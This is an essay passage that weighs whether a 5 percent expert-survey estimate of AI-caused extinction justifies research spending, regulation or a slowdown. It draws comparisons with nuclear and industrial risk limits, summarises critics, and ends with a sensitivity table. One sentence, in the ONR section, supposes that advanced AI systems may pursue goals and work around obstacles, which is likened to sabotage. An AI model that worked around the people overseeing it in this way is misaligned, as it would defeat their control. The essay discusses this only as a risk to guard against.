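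That cut-off depends heavily on the assumption that even the first dollar buys little safety. Much smaller programmes could still be worthwhile. If we value the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, the total is $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 billion programme then pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 1 in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1 percent, the programme would have to remove one part in 34,000 of it. A good research programme could plausibly do that, though it would be very hard to verify.

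Both calculations assume the catastrophe would kill everyone. But the extinction questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which some people might survive comfortably, so a reader should use a lower value for that part of the risk.

### What an industrial regulator would allow

Another way to judge whether 5 percent is large is to compare it with the risks that regulators permit. The median answer to the extinction question with a 100-year limit was 5 percent. If the risk were the same every year, the yearly figure would be

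1 − 0.95^(1/100) = 0.051 percent,

or about 1 in 2,000.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states that a site's total risk of nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people should not exceed 1 in 100,000 per year. The survey median, converted to an annual risk, is about five times the HSE limit and fifty times the ONR limit, for an outcome that could kill billions.

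Operators still have duties when they stay under the limit. ONR explains that tolerating a risk means living with it for certain benefits while reducing it further where possible. British operators have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten, so an operator might have to pay up to ten times what the expected-value formula would justify.

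But the comparison with AI is imperfect. Nuclear engineers can analyse how pumps and valves fail, while the survey respondents mostly guessed. Counting AI accidents so far wouldn't help much. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe current systems, not the future ones that worry people. The yearly figure also assumes a constant risk, whereas researchers who worry about HLMI presumably expect most of the danger around the time it arrives.

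HSE warns against applying its limits to other dangers. It derived its criterion for accidents that kill many people from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. Most of ONR's numerical targets are policy guidance, not legal limits.

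ONR doesn't use its numerical framework for security threats, because an intelligent adversary acts deliberately and failing equipment doesn't. Many people who worry about AI expect advanced systems to pursue goals and work around obstacles, which resembles sabotage more than mechanical failure. If they are right, even a nuclear regulator would probably not express the danger as a yearly probability.

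Price suggests commercial aviation as another comparison. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the accident rate is roughly one per 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, though it is unclear what in AI would correspond to one flight. These comparisons show that 5 percent would be an extraordinary risk in any regulated industry, but not that the estimate is right.

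### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have neither for extinction from AI and can only use their own judgment. In the forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among skilled generalist forecasters.

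A good record on other questions wouldn't tell us which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. We would need about a trillion forecasts to tell from Brier scores which forecaster was better. Someone could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record.

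There is also a political argument that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from releasing AI models openly would burden the people who wanted to use them, and would owe those people a better explanation than a survey median.

This is a good argument against using the 5 percent figure alone to justify a ban. It is weaker against a modest reasoner who is deciding what to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Grace replies that governments have to guess anyway, because deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology means guessing at its benefits and harms. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

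Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while Price puts it on people who want to dismiss the risk. Both can be right, because banning a model restricts people's freedom but funding an investigation doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay objects that if nobody can forecast the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a sensible policy should also work well if the risk is high.

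Safety regulators don't usually become less strict when a risk is uncertain. HSE, for example, requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially when the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations.

A single probability doesn't show what kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die on which you have seen one star and two blank faces. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3, but you have evidence for only one starred face out of six, and up to four faces could have stars. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against one is.

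One researcher might answer 5 percent in the survey because they have strong reasons to put the risk of extinction at that level. Another might have hardly any evidence but think the little there is favours safety by 19 to 1, and so give the same answer. The second answer is a much better reason to fund research because it rests on so little evidence.

### Hunches and distraction

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent, Amanda Shendruk objected to giving such estimates at all. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and estimates of the risk of flying on a century of safety data, but no such record exists for extinction caused by AI. In her view, combining experts' hunches only turns many baseless numbers into one.

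Shendruk is right that averaging can't create evidence that nobody had. But the alternative to a hunch of 5 percent is another hunch, because someone who ignores the risk is in effect guessing that it is close to 0. A modest reasoner therefore has to choose whose guess to use. Philip Ball thinks AI insiders are a particularly bad choice. According to the summary of Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. But in the 2023 survey, researchers in academia gave the worst outcome the same median probability as those in industry, so working for AI companies doesn't explain the 5 percent.

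Shendruk also worries that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, such as a scam that used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. This would be a good reason not to let extinction dominate AI policy, but it doesn't make extinction less likely. Price argues that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk because decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Some measures, such as testing systems before release, could help with both.

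### When huge stakes overwhelm small probabilities

If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in its probability could seem to outweigh nearly everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. On this reasoning, the exact probability hardly matters, and anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can demand unlimited resources.

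One option is to count only people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that the appeal to future generations would justify reducing existential risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so they think democratic governments can't base policy on it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't have this implication, and they argue that it already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

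With 8.2 billion lives at stake, tiny reductions in risk don't dominate an expected-value calculation, since a one-in-a-trillion reduction saves less than a hundredth of a life on average. A 5 percent risk is also far larger than the tiny probabilities that Pascal's wager requires, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

But the worry still applies to particular projects. If Gowers's mathematicians reduced the risk by 0.0001 percentage points instead of 0.1, they would save 8,200 expected lives instead of 8.2 million, and nobody could tell from the results which had happened. They could also accidentally increase the risk, for instance by discovering something that made AI systems more capable. A 5 percent risk therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular project to reduce it is worth funding.

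### The good outcomes

The 2023 respondents gave advanced AI a median 10 percent chance of being extremely good for humanity, twice the median for extremely bad. Anyone who uses the survey to argue for a slowdown should therefore count what people would lose by waiting.

Giving up AI's benefits could be a substantial loss. In an earlier study by Jones, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online extension of that model, allows for economic growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also adds the option of pausing to work on safety, which would only delay the benefits, whereas extinction would prevent them.

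A one-year pause in AI development could save more lives than it loses even if it reduced extinction risk only slightly. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, to favor the case for speed, that AI would prevent all those deaths if the outcome were extremely good. With a 10 percent chance of that outcome, a year's delay would lose 6 million lives in expectation. To save as many, the delay would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 6 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points, which is 1/68 of a 5 percent risk. This rough calculation leaves out lost economic growth, but also the lives of future people. It shows that a high probability of good outcomes doesn't by itself defeat the argument for slowing down.

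### Whether anything would help

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk. The 2023 survey described the alignment problem as the danger that advanced AI does exactly what you ask for and not what you want, and 57 percent of those asked thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably improve safety far more than a better mathematical theory would, especially in the short term.

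The 5 percent can't settle this doubt, because it isn't clear what respondents assumed about human behaviour. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares the situation with an asteroid threat. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but we would still need to prepare. Similarly, a researcher may have answered 5 percent because they expect a great deal of safety work. If so, cutting that work because 5 percent seems low would raise the risk.

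Doubt about solutions weakens the case for a large budget more than the case for investigation, since people would find out what works by investigating. Such doubt also weakens the case for a slowdown if researchers wouldn't use the extra time well.

For an individual, the question is usually whether to donate money or change career. *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends considering both, although its writer puts the risk at only a few percent. Gowers admits that he long avoided the subject because he feared what it might demand of him, a reluctance that is understandable but isn't evidence about AI. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it.

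### Deferring to what researchers would do

A modest reasoner who adopts the researchers' probabilities might seem obliged to adopt their practical judgments too. Grace and colleagues asked about several of these judgments in 2023, and the answers don't all support the same conclusion.

Seventy percent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority. The team defined such research broadly, with examples that included making algorithms easier to interpret and, in one version of the question, reducing bias, so this result doesn't show support for research on extinction risk in particular. Fifty-four percent called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years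 would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 percent chose faster, 35 percent chose slower, and 27 percent chose the current pace.

A researcher can consistently give extinction a 5 percent chance and decline to rank alignment work above other research. They might think the problem important but too early to solve, or expect ordinary product development to solve most of it. Respondents may also favor their own kind of work. And they compared alignment only with other problems in AI, not with everything else a government could fund.

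A modest reasoner should defer to people on questions they are better placed to answer. AI researchers know more than most people about whether alignment work is likely to succeed, so their lukewarm view of its value should make a modest reasoner somewhat more cautious about spending a very large amount on it. Researchers have no special authority on how much danger the rest of humanity should accept in exchange for faster growth or better medicine, which depends largely on values. On that question, a modest reasoner could look to economists, moral philosophers or the public.

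The researchers' practical judgments support investigation and some increase in spending on safety. They don't settle whether to slow AI development, even for a reader who defers to the researchers on everything, because the researchers are almost evenly divided on that question.

When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 percent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". That result is consistent with taking extinction risk seriously, because a researcher can think that most of the public worries about the wrong things and still see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe for other reasons.

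### How much depends on the exact figure

The table applies the tests above to the survey's median of 5 percent and mean of about 16 percent, and to two much lower credences that a sceptical reader might hold. It treats each as a risk spread evenly over a century. The spending column uses Jones's baseline assumptions, and the last column shows how much of the total risk a one-year delay would have to remove to make up for the 6 million expected lives that might be lost by delaying.

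| Risk over a century | Risk per year | Compared with ONR's limit for 100 or more deaths | Best spending in Jones's model, share of GDP per year | Share of the risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | equal to it | 0% | 73% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times | 0% | 7% |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 51 times | 8% | 1.5% |
| 16% | 1 in 570 | 174 times | 21% | 0.5% |

The case for investigation holds in every row. Even a 0.1 percent risk means 8.2 million expected deaths, and research into whether the danger is real would cost very little by comparison. The case starts to fail only at much lower figures. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone* puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million, which would mean about 820 expected deaths. At that level, AI would no longer stand out among the many dangers researchers could study. But a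 modest reasoner would need a good reason to set the AI researchers' answers aside so completely.

How much to spend depends more on the figure. Small programmes can be worthwhile in every row if they are reasonably effective, but spending several percent of GDP requires a risk above about 2.4 percent on Jones's assumptions. The survey's median is only about twice that, so a reader who gives half their weight to a prior near zero ends up close to the cut-off. The more effectively spending reduces the risk, the lower the cut-off.

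If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, the case for a slowdown is very weak, because a one-year delay would have to remove nearly three quarters of that risk to be worthwhile. At the median of 5 percent or the mean of 16 percent, the delay would have to remove very little of the risk, so the choice between the two matters much less than whether a slowdown would make AI safer at all. A slowdown that let less careful developers take the lead could be harmful even if the risk were 16 percent.
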